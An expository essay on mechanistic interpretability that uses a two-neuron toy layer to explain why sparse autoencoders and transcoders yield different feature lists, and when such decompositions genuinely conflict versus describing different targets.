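# When Two Decompositions of a Neural Network Contradict Each Other and When They Describe Different Things

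## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the puzzle of differing features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Training sets those numbers, often billions of them, and nobody decides what any single one is for, so a trained network has no labelled parts. Researchers usually start with a decomposition, a way of writing the network's activations, computation or weights as a sum of simpler parts that a person can study one at a time.

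Researchers have several methods for decomposing a neural network, and these often return different parts for the same network. Two popular methods, the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder, can produce different lists of "features" from the same layer of the same language model. One list may be wrong, or the lists may describe different things, or they may describe the same thing in different notations. We can't tell which without knowing exactly what each method does.

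### Activation vectors, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at every stage of processing, by a list of numbers called an activation vector. An activation vector is like an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry in the list. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, uses vectors with 768 entries, and large models use thousands. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the entries, and a vector can point along a given direction strongly, weakly or not at all.

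Processing runs through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because the blocks only add to it, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have written so far, so it makes sense to ask what a particular block contributed.

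The MLP is the block that matters here. Write x for the vector it receives and y for the vector it adds to the stream. Leaving out constant offsets, the classic version computes

y = W₂·ReLU(W₁·x)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices, tables of weights that training has fixed. ReLU is a simple rule that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of W₁, together with the matching column of W₂, makes up one neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, applies ReLU, and adds its column of W₂ to the output, scaled by the result. So a neuron has a direction that it reads, a strength on the current input, and a direction that it writes. (Many recent models use "gated" neurons, with a more elaborate rule for the strength. The ReLU version is enough for what follows.)

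### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons look like a ready-made way to divide a network into parts. If a neuron had a large activation on the word "blue", stayed near zero elsewhere, and pushed the model's output towards blue things when an experimenter increased its activation, one could label it "blue" and move on to the next neuron.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues' definition requires more than a correlation. The neuron's value must be large for two concepts, and changing that value must change the model's behaviour on both.

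In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a controlled experiment to produce neurons that combine several patterns. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with MLP layers in which only 8 of 8,192 neurons could be active at once. The neurons they sampled from these layers were easy to label. They then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the wide layers. A typical neuron in the narrow copy drew 80% of its activity from roughly 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the copy combined body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

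The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. A network could therefore give each of m concepts its own direction even when m is much larger than d. The directions would interfere a little, but the interference stays tolerable so long as few concepts are present at any one time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires each feature to be active only rarely. A single neuron would then respond to many concepts and look polysemantic, even though each concept has its own direction.

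In the Korznikov experiment, the researchers imposed the compression from 8,192 neurons to 1,024. It is less certain whether large language models develop the same arrangement on their own. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the features do not outnumber the neurons.

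### Learned dictionaries and the sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, there are more of them than dimensions, and only a few are present at a time, then a method can search for them. It looks for a large set of directions such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists used this idea in the 1990s to break natural images into components, which they compared with the activity of cells in the visual cortex.

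The set of learned directions is called the dictionary, and each unit of it is a latent. A latent has a direction that it writes and an activation, which is a number for how strongly the latent is present on the current input. Many papers call latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues note that "latent" has become common because "feature" already stands for several ideas.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that rebuilds an activation vector from itself by way of such a dictionary. Trained on the MLP output y, it has the form

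z = σ(W_enc·y)

y ≈ W_dec·z = W_dec·σ(W_enc·y)

again without the constant offsets. The list z is the code, with one activation per latent, and it is usually many times longer than y. Column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i writes. The function σ is ReLU or a relative of it.

With nothing else in place, this would be pointless, since a code longer than the vector can simply copy it. The work comes from a second term in the training loss:

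L_SAE = ‖y − W_dec·z‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

Training minimises the average of this loss over many tokens. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The whole loss, error measure plus penalties, is the decomposition's objective.

Researchers would like to penalise L0, the number of latents with a non-zero activation. But training works by small adjustments, and moving an activation from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't change L0, so L0 gives no signal to train on. The formula therefore penalises L1, the sum of the absolute activations. The L1 penalty pushes activations down even for latents that are plainly present, which researchers call shrinkage. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column also halves the penalty without changing the output, so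 SAE builders usually hold every decoder column at length one. Others drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

### The transcoder

An SAE takes the layer's output y as given, so explaining how the layer produced a particular latent means going back to the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) observe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the first thorough study of transcoders, that an SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own ReLU to account for.

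A transcoder instead predicts a component's output from its input, through a sparse code:

z = σ(W_in·x)

y ≈ W_out·z = W_out·σ(W_in·x)

L_TC = ‖y − W_out·z‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

A transcoder has the same structure as the MLP but is much wider and has far fewer units active at a time, so a researcher can replace the MLP with it. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of W_in), which determines what it reads from x, and a decoder vector (its column of W_out), which it writes to the output.

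The transcoder formula differs from the SAE formula only in that the encoder receives x instead of y. Both losses measure error against the same y. OpenMOSS's *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*, a documentation page for a software library that trains both kinds, explains that an SAE reads and rebuilds at one point in the network, while a transcoder reads at one point and rebuilds at another. The page's sample settings use vectors of 768 numbers and a dictionary 32 times larger, with 24,576 latents, of which 64 may be active on a token. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts both methods in one framework, in which an SAE is the case where the vector to rebuild is also the input.

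The target of a decomposition is what it is trained to match. The target is the vector y for an SAE on the MLP's output and the map from x to y for a transcoder.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Sharkey and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders and transcoders decompose the activations entering or leaving a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself. Methods that decompose the weights try to address this objection.

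### Scoring a dictionary

Papers report L0 as an average, the mean number of active latents per token, and lower means sparser. For accuracy the common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here ŷ is the reconstruction and ȳ is the mean of y over the data. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1. The FVU can also exceed 1, as it did when Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B.

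A low FVU also does not guarantee that the reconstruction keeps what the rest of the model uses, so researchers put the reconstruction into the running model as well and measure how much its predictions change. The two tests can rank dictionaries differently. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear correction on top of their cut-down neurons, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite having a much higher FVU.

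### Two dictionaries for one layer

Korznikov and colleagues compared an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP layer of their story model. By construction, every output of the layer is a sum of exactly 8 neuron vectors, so its parts are known. They gave each dictionary 8,192 latents, of which 8 could be active, and found the closest latent to each neuron's output vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed the number of active latents or the sparsity rule. The two dictionaries clearly differed even though the layer, its outputs, the dictionary size and the sparsity were the same. The model has only five layers, but it is hard to see why its small size would produce the gap.

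In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders on ordinary language models of up to two billion parameters. They found the transcoder latents easier to interpret and advised researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. This advice could mean that SAE latents describe the layer falsely, or that they accurately describe something less useful to know.

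Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that, in the models' later layers, around half of all latent activations come from latents that align with a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. This is surprising because transcoders were meant to provide an alternative to neurons. A researcher may therefore have three partly overlapping lists of candidate parts for one layer, made up of neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and transcoder latents.

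### The two-neuron example

In a real layer, thousands of latents and imperfect reconstructions make it hard to see what any two lists are at odds over. A layer with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let its input be a pair of numbers x = (x₁, x₂) and its output

f(x) = ReLU(x₁)·v + ReLU(x₂)·v

where v is a vector of length one. One neuron reads x₁, the other reads x₂, and both write in the direction v. As an illustration, x₁ could be the strength of the evidence that a word is a Polish surname, x₂ the same for English surnames, and v the direction for "surname". Suppose also that x₁ and x₂ are never negative in the training data. On such inputs ReLU changes nothing, and the output is just (x₁ + x₂)·v.

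Here are four decompositions of this layer.

- A is an SAE with one latent. It reads the output y along v, so its activation is ReLU(v·y), and it writes v.
- B is a transcoder with two latents. Their activations are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and both write v.
- C is a transcoder with one latent. Its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and it writes v.
- B* is B with the encoders halved and the decoders doubled. Its activations are ReLU(x₁/2) and ReLU(x₂/2), and both latents write 2v.

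The table gives the layer's output and each decomposition's code on three inputs, then two measures of sparsity on the input (1, 1).

| | Output f(x) | A | B | C | B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code on (2, 0) | 2v | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Code on (1, 1) | 2v | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (½, ½) |
| Code on (0, 3) | 3v | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 1½) |
| Active latents (L0) on (1, 1) | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of activations (L1) on (1, 1) | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

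Each decomposition's reconstruction is the sum of its latents' activations, each multiplied by the direction that latent writes. On (1, 1), A and C give 2·v, B gives 1·v + 1·v, and B* gives ½·2v + ½·2v, all of which equal the layer's output, 2v. The reconstructions also match the layer's output on the other two rows and on every input with no negative entry. All four decompositions have zero error and an FVU of 0 on the training data.

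Ranking transcoders by L0 favors C over B, because C uses one latent on (1, 1) where B needs two, and they tie on the other two inputs. The L1 penalty does not favor C, because B's two activations on (1, 1) add up to 2, the same as C's single activation. It does favor B*, through the loophole described above, but requiring decoder columns to have length one would exclude B*, whose columns have length two. C's output can differ from the layer's on inputs with a negative entry. This is an example of the concern in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) that a sparse replacement implements a different mechanism from the original.

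Suppose four researchers each trained one of these. The researcher with A reports that the layer's output has a single feature, v. The researcher with B reports two features, one for x₁ and one for x₂, that write the same thing. The researcher with C reports a single feature that reads the sum of the inputs. The researcher with B* also reports two features, but at half the strength and with twice the effect. All four reconstructions are perfect. Do A, B, C and B* disagree, and if so, about what?

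## What a decomposition claims, and what makes two claims incompatible

A dictionary is a set of vectors, which are neither true nor false, so the four dictionaries can't contradict each other. Claims about the network can, but a researcher hasn't made one until she says what her dictionary is supposed to show. The claim "the layer has two features" is vague. The researcher with B might mean that two latents are enough to reproduce the layer's output, which B's zero error proves. She might also mean that the layer contains exactly two working parts, which B's zero error can't prove, because C reproduces the same outputs with one latent.

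### Five kinds of statement

Researchers use dictionaries to support five kinds of statement. In the table, f is the component under study, S is a set of inputs, and k, ε, δ and θ are numbers the researcher must choose.

| Kind | In words | Logical form | Example from the two-neuron layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code claim | A sparse code with this error exists for these activations | There exist a dictionary W and, for each activation y, a code z with at most k active latents, such that ‖y − W·z‖² averages at most ε over S | Some one-latent dictionary rebuilds the outputs exactly on non-negative inputs |
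| Map claim | This sparse map approximates the component on these inputs | For the named map g, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² averages at most ε over S | C matches the layer on non-negative inputs |
| Response claim | This latent responds to such-and-such inputs | For every x in S, zᵢ(x) > θ if and only if x has property P | B's first latent is active exactly when there is evidence of a Polish surname |
| Intervention claim | Altering this latent's counterpart in the network would have this effect | On inputs in S, replacing h by h′ inside the network changes the outcome by Δ, give or take δ | Setting the first neuron to zero on (1, 1) halves the output |
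| Inventory claim | These are the features the network uses, and there are no others | For every u, u is a feature the network uses if and only if u is on the list F | The layer's features are ReLU(x₁)·v and ReLU(x₂)·v, and there are no others |

A code claim requires only that a suitable dictionary exists, and the trained dictionary serves as proof. A map claim is about one specific map, so its truth depends on that map. Response claims almost always have exceptions in practice, so a careful researcher adds a further tolerance, such as "nine times out of ten". For an intervention claim, the researcher must also decide what to alter in the network. A latent is part of the dictionary, not the network, so its counterpart in the network could be a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction in an activation vector.

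The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts claims about features into six levels of evidence. At the lowest level, some decoder can recover information about a feature from the activations. At the highest, an account of the network in terms of features correctly predicts the effects of changes that were not used to fit that account. The levels rank claims by how much a researcher has shown, whereas the five kinds of claim differ in logical form. Even evidence at the highest level does not establish an inventory claim, because two different accounts could both predict well.

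### The test for incompatibility

Comparing two statements requires writing each one out in full, including its target, inputs, error measure, tolerance, interventions and the meanings of its terms. The statements are incompatible if no possible network could make both of them true. The test has to cover all possible networks because two unrelated statements can both be false of a particular trained network.

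Two claims that seem to conflict often turn out to be compatible once each is written out in full. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. One researcher reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, since h is then 0. It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% when p is 0.05. Another researcher allows only linear decoders, which never recover more than 50%, however rare the features are. If she reports that the features are not recoverable, she seems to contradict the first researcher, but both are correct because she means recoverable by a linear decoder and the first researcher allows nonlinear ones. The survey explains some clashing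 theoretical results in the same way. With k features active at once, one result requires a layer whose width grows roughly with k², and another requires a width that grows roughly with k. They differ because the k² result applies only to linear decoders.

If two claims do conflict, they are either contraries or contradictories. Contraries can't both be true but may both be false. "The layer has exactly two features" and "the layer has exactly one feature" are contraries, since the layer might have three. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "exactly two" and "not exactly two". Refuting one of two contraries doesn't establish the other. Even if an experiment showed that a sparse autoencoder's latents misdescribe a layer, a transcoder's latents might misdescribe it too.

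Two claims that assign different maps to a layer are contraries only if their tolerances are small enough. B and C agree on non-negative inputs, so consider inputs whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The two maps differ most at (1, −1), where B gives v and C gives 0, a distance of 1. Suppose one researcher claims that B matches the layer to within δ on every such input, and another claims the same for C. If δ is below ½, no layer could satisfy both claims, because no output is that close to both v and 0. If δ is ½ or more, a layer that computes the average of B and C would satisfy both. The real layer computes B exactly, so when δ is ½ the claim about C is false, even though it is compatible with the claim about B.

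The same arithmetic holds for average errors, and it allows two accurate transcoders to differ widely. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distance between two maps can be as large as the sum of their root-mean-square distances from the layer. If two transcoders each have an FVU of 0.2, the mean squared difference between them can reach (√0.2 + √0.2)² = 0.8 of the layer's variance, even though both researchers correctly report that their transcoder explains 80% of the layer's variance.

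### Why code claims never conflict and inventory claims do

A code claim is an existence claim, so one example is enough to establish it. An SAE with 64 active latents and an SAE with 32 can each establish a code claim about the same activations, and the two claims are compatible. A transcoder can be an example too, since its latents also add up to approximately y. A code claim can conflict only with a denial, such as "no dictionary with 32 active latents gets the error this low", and training one more dictionary can't establish such a denial.

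By contrast, two different inventory claims about one target are always contraries. If two lists differ, something is on one and missing from the other, so one claim implies that the network uses it as a feature and the other implies that it doesn't. The conflict comes from the words "and there are no others." Without them, B's researcher says only that the layer uses ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and C's researcher says only that it uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so both could be right about a layer that uses all three.

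Two lists can also look different but be equivalent. B* is B rescaled, and few people would call it a rival inventory. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for this. In its terms, a typical experiment supports ∃S, "there is a set of parts S that produces this effect", while calling S "the mechanism" asserts ∃!S (mod ~), "there is exactly one such S, apart from differences that don't count". The formula is about circuits, which are groups of connected components, but it also applies to dictionaries, where ~ usually covers the order and scale of the latents. Under that convention, B and B* are the same inventory, and C is a different one. A and B are compatible for a different reason, because A's list describes the vector y and B's describes the map from x to y.

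Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs could support an inventory claim, which they described as "a unique and complete list of atomic features". Larger SAEs had features that smaller ones lacked, so the smaller lists were incomplete. When they trained SAEs on the decoder directions of another SAE, latents from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so those latents weren't atomic. Both results count against the inventory claims but don't contradict any code claim. The same is true of the finding that retraining an SAE from a new random start changes many of its latents.

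In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of a certain form. They found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour with no error, and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. They call the candidates incompatible, but by the test above this is right only if each claims to be the only explanation, since several circuits can all reproduce the behaviour with no error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a similar check on pretrained language models, covering every subset of the neurons that a demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Whether a circuit is unique may therefore depend on the inputs, which is a reason to state them.

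### Response and intervention claims

Two response claims can conflict only if they are about the same latent, and the usual cause is a wrong or vague label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous latents whose automatically generated labels don't fit their behaviour, either in what activates them or in what happens when an experimenter steers the model with them. It also points out that published results tend to feature the latents with the clearest meanings, and that the existence of some interpretable latents doesn't imply that most are interpretable.

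Two labels for one latent can both be right. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a latent that researchers label by comparing two sets of texts. If the honest texts are also the formal ones, the data fit "honesty" and "formality" equally well, and each label is correct relative to that comparison. The labels conflict when someone claims that they hold for all text. Rude but honest letters could then help decide between them.

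Claims about interventions depend heavily on the details of the intervention. Suppose one researcher sets a group of neurons to zero and the model's answer changes. Another replaces the neurons' values with values recorded on other inputs, a procedure called resampling, and the answer stays the same. "These neurons matter" and "these neurons don't matter" are then short for statements about different interventions, so they don't contradict each other. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the results of zeroing and resampling the same neurons disagreed completely.

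Neuroscientists had already found that two ways of disabling the same brain region can suggest opposite conclusions about its role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a region involved in singing in zebra finches. Briefly silencing the region disrupts the song at once, but destroying it permanently causes only a temporary deficit. The silencing alone would suggest that the song depends on the region, and the long-term recovery alone would suggest that it doesn't. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sudden silencing, which also disturbs downstream circuits. Something similar happens in language models, where later components can partly compensate when an experimenter removes an attention head.

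If two researchers agree on the intervention, the inputs and the outcome to measure, their claims conflict when their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of their tolerances. An experiment can then show that at least one is wrong. In the two-neuron layer, A's researcher says that removing the direction v from the output on (1, 1) leaves nothing, and B's researcher says that silencing the first neuron leaves half. Both are right, because they remove different things. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a similar published case, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour and a third found both partly correct and incomparable.

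### Inventory claims in the literature

Papers usually imply "and there are no others" rather than write it. Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a widely cited review, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. It also refers to searching for "the true, disentangled features" and to "ground truth network features". The words "the" and "true" suggest that there is one correct list, so these are inventory claims, or at least promises of one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets the goal of enumerating all the features that the network encodes, which also makes sense only if there is a definite list.

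It is less clear whether Sharkey and colleagues think a network has a single correct list of parts. They ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", a metaphor from Plato which suggests that the network has natural places to cut. But they add "for the purposes of interpretability", and they treat decomposition as one step in a cycle. Researchers decompose the network, form hypotheses about what the parts do, test them, and revise the decomposition or the hypotheses when the tests fail. Someone could follow this procedure without believing that it leads to a single list.

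Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often wording exceeds evidence in interpretability papers. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated the strength of each paper's method and of its language, and seven models, including Opus, then repeated the ratings independently. Phrases such as "the circuit" counted as claims of the strongest kind. On the main count, 53.5% of the claims had language that could suggest more than the method showed. The figure fell to 47% after they excused the claims that scored high only because of "the" or a conventional verb. The models agreed only moderately on how strong the language was. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings can't distinguish an author who means "the only circuit" from one who means "the circuit we found". The study therefore measures how often readers could take a paper to be claiming too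 much, and doesn't show that the underlying findings are wrong.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the idea that a network has a single correct decomposition, which they call "the One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the correct one, because the choice depends on what a biologist wants to explain. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to feature splitting, in which a change in the experimenter's settings yields more and finer latents. They argue that splitting, which researchers often treat as a defect, is a defect only if there is one right granularity. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention for the purpose at hand.

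Levels account for some of the differences between dictionaries. On non-negative inputs, C's single activation is the sum of B's two, so C could count as a coarser description of the same layer, much as an organ is a coarser unit than a cell. But on (1, −1) C predicts 0 and the layer gives v, and no choice of level makes that prediction correct. Pluralism about levels removes the conflict between two inventories by giving up the words "and there are no others". It can't rescue a map claim that is false on the inputs it covers. (How far a difference in the question can go towards removing conflicts is a general problem about scientific models, which the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty has discussed in terms of "what-questions".)

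More modestly, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat their choice of part, such as the neuron, the latent or the circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers usually start with a favourite kind of part and, when the method gives good results, assume that the network is organised in those parts. Hu and colleagues advise them to say exactly which behaviour needs explaining and then check neighbouring levels. If single neurons seem to carry the information, for instance, this means testing whether the rest of the population still carries it without them. In the prefrontal cortex it does, since experimenters could still decode task variables after they excluded the individually selective neurons. Hu and colleagues also describe SAE latents as a non-unique decomposition that leaves the mechanism underdetermined. Two different inventories still conflict as hypotheses, but treating them this way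 obliges the researcher to look for an experiment that one of them would fail.

### The realist's reply

A realist about features thinks that a network has a definite set of features, which interpretability research should try to find. She can accept everything said so far about code claims and reply that they avoid conflict by having very little content. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If near-random directions can score that well, a researcher who claims only a good score has learned little about the network.

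Her best argument is about showing that something is absent. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the two-neuron layer has any part devoted to Polish surnames. C reproduces the layer perfectly on the researcher's data, and its only latent responds to surnames of either kind. The researcher wrongly concludes that there is no such part, when in fact the first neuron depends only on x₁. C's map claim was true on that data, but only a true inventory claim would have justified the conclusion. Likewise, people who want to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users need to know that nothing is missing from the list.

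A pragmatist would answer that the researcher could have tested for Polish surnames directly, by changing x₁ alone and watching the neurons, without a complete list. Leask and colleagues suggest something similar for SAEs, advising researchers either to look for other ways of finding canonical units or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task. This approach works when the researcher knows what to look for, but it helps less when the worry is about a mechanism nobody has thought of.

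Joshi and colleagues make a related argument against pragmatism. Success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out the internal explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and classifiers built on SAE latents that fail on unfamiliar data. They favour the view that evidence can settle the structure shared by all the descriptions that fit it, even if there is no one true list, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points. How much structure a researcher needs depends on the task. Steering a model may require only the right subspace, a group of directions taken together, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

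A realist could accept this and make a narrower inventory claim, such as that these are the only subspaces the layer uses on these inputs. That claim is still worth making for anyone who wants to argue from what the list leaves out, but reconstruction error and sparsity can't support it by themselves. C has the same error as B and is sparser, but C's list is the wrong one.

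## Different targets: reconstructing a layer's output or imitating its computation

The SAE A and the transcoder B both reproduce the two-neuron layer's output with zero error, but A's researcher reports one feature and B's reports two. Both reports can be right because the encoders of A and B read different vectors.

### Two inputs with the same output

An SAE trained on a layer's output computes its code from that output, y, as σ(W_enc·y). So if two inputs x and x′ give the same output, the SAE must give them the same code. A larger dictionary, a different sparsity rule or longer training wouldn't change this. A transcoder computes its code from the layer's input, as σ(W_in·x), so its codes for x and x′ can differ.

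The inputs (2, 0) and (1, 1) are such a pair, since A's activation is 2 on both while B's codes differ. If x₁ and x₂ are the evidence for Polish and English surnames, the first input is a word that looks strongly Polish, and the second is a word that looks a little Polish and a little English. No SAE on this output could have a latent for Polish surnames, because the layer has already added the two kinds of evidence together. A transcoder could have one, and B does, but C is a transcoder without one.

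Someone using A can claim that every output of the layer is a multiple of v. This is true for all inputs, including those with negative entries, because both neurons write v. Someone using B can claim that the layer writes v with strength ReLU(x₁) and again with strength ReLU(x₂), which is also true for all inputs. The claims are complementary because A's is about what the layer writes and B's is about what triggers the writing. B's claim is more informative because adding B's two activations gives A's activation, but B's activations can't be calculated from A's.

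Both counts, one and two, are correct. One vector is enough to rebuild any output of the layer, but no transcoder with a single latent can match the layer on every input. Plotted against x₁ and x₂, the strength of the output along v is a surface with creases along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and a single ReLU makes only one crease.

Exact ties like this one are probably rare in a real layer, whose output has hundreds or thousands of entries. Near ties have almost the same effect. A ReLU SAE's code changes gradually as y changes, so two inputs with nearly the same output get nearly the same code. (TopK can jump when two latents are close to tied.)

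The limitation applies to the SAE's dictionary as well as its codes. Suppose someone recorded a layer's inputs and outputs on a million tokens, then shuffled the outputs so that each input was paired with the output from another token. The shuffling would make no difference to the SAE, because its loss depends only on the outputs y, but a transcoder trained on the shuffled pairs could do little better than predict the average output. An SAE's dictionary is therefore evidence about which outputs occur but not, by itself, about which inputs produce them.

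This matters most to researchers who trace effects through several layers. Shi and colleagues consider a model with a transcoder in place of every MLP. When a later latent j is active, the direct contribution that an earlier latent i makes to it is a product:

contribution of i to j = zᵢ · (uⱼ·dᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is the vector it writes and uⱼ is the vector that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the input, so a researcher can calculate uⱼ·dᵢ once from the weights and reuse it for every input. With SAEs, the corresponding path runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, and both factors depend on the input. If a later latent reads along v, a researcher using B can immediately calculate that the two latents contribute 2 and 0 on the input (2, 0), and 1 and 1 on (1, 1). A researcher using A finds a contribution of 2 on both inputs.

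### SAEs on the input and on the residual stream

Researchers also train SAEs on other vectors, such as the MLP's input x. An SAE trained on x can easily separate (2, 0) from (1, 1). But its target is x, so its loss would be the same whatever the layer computed, even if the layer ignored x₂.

An SAE on the residual stream after the layer takes x + y as input. Suppose the stream has separate directions for x₁, x₂ and v, with nothing along v before the layer runs. Afterwards, the strengths along these directions are (2, 0, 2) for one input and (1, 1, 2) for the other, so the SAE can distinguish the two inputs. From the SAE alone, we can't tell whether this layer or an earlier one wrote the 2 along v.

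| Decomposition | Reads | Rebuilds | Can its codes for (2, 0) and (1, 1) differ? | What its loss ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP output | y | y | No | Which inputs produced y |
| SAE on the MLP input | x | x | Yes | What the layer does with x |
| SAE on the stream after the layer | x + y | x + y | Yes | Which part this layer wrote |
| Transcoder | x | y | Yes | What later layers do with y |

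*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links the SAEs on an MLP's input and output by training them together, with a loss term that favours sparse connections between their latents. This supports statements such as "this feature in the MLP's output came from only these few input features". A transcoder latent supports a looser statement, that the MLP does some computation related to a concept. The paper concludes that there is not yet a meaningful way to compare the two methods quantitatively, because they produce such different kinds of explanation. An SAE on the MLP output and a transcoder are easier to compare, at least on error, because they reconstruct the same vector.

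### Features of the activations and features of the model

The shuffling example suggests a broader worry, that an SAE may pick up patterns in the data which the network never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this worry to argue against studying any layer's vectors in isolation. It distinguishes "features of the activations", which help to explain the statistical structure of the vectors, from "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. Roughly, features of the activations give the shortest description of the vectors, while features of the model give the simplest causal graph, in which each feature is a node and links show which features help to compute which others.

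One of the essay's examples is a network whose two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, although the network treats them as unrelated. Someone studying the activations would find the curve and might think it important. A simpler case would arise in the two-neuron layer if the data contained only surnames that looked equally Polish and English, so that x₁ always equalled x₂. An SAE could then reconstruct the input without error using one latent that writes equally to both entries. That latent would reflect the choice of surnames, not the layer's computation, which still uses a separate neuron for each entry.

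Sparsity can also favour the wrong grouping. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could use two latents for colour and two for shape, with two active at a time, or one latent for each combination, with one active at a time. The second option is sparser, so the SAE learns "red square" even though the network uses "red" and "square".

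This doesn't always happen, as the Apollo researchers pointed out when they discussed the essay with its readers. If k colours and k shapes are present at once, the combined code needs k² active latents and the separate code needs 2k. The combined code is sparser when k is 1, they tie when k is 2, and the separate code is sparser when k is 3 or more. But in each case the network could be using either grouping, and the activations at a single layer can't show which one it uses.

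In a third example, a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons' activations approximates x². The rest of the network uses only that sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters. Training an SAE to reconstruct the ten activations does not favor that direction. A reader who tried this recovered the direction from gradients, which measure how the output changes with each activation. The example is a bigger problem for SAEs trained on neuron activations than for SAEs trained on an MLP's output, because the output matrix has already discarded the other nine directions. The same problem arises in the next layer, though, if that layer uses only some directions of y.

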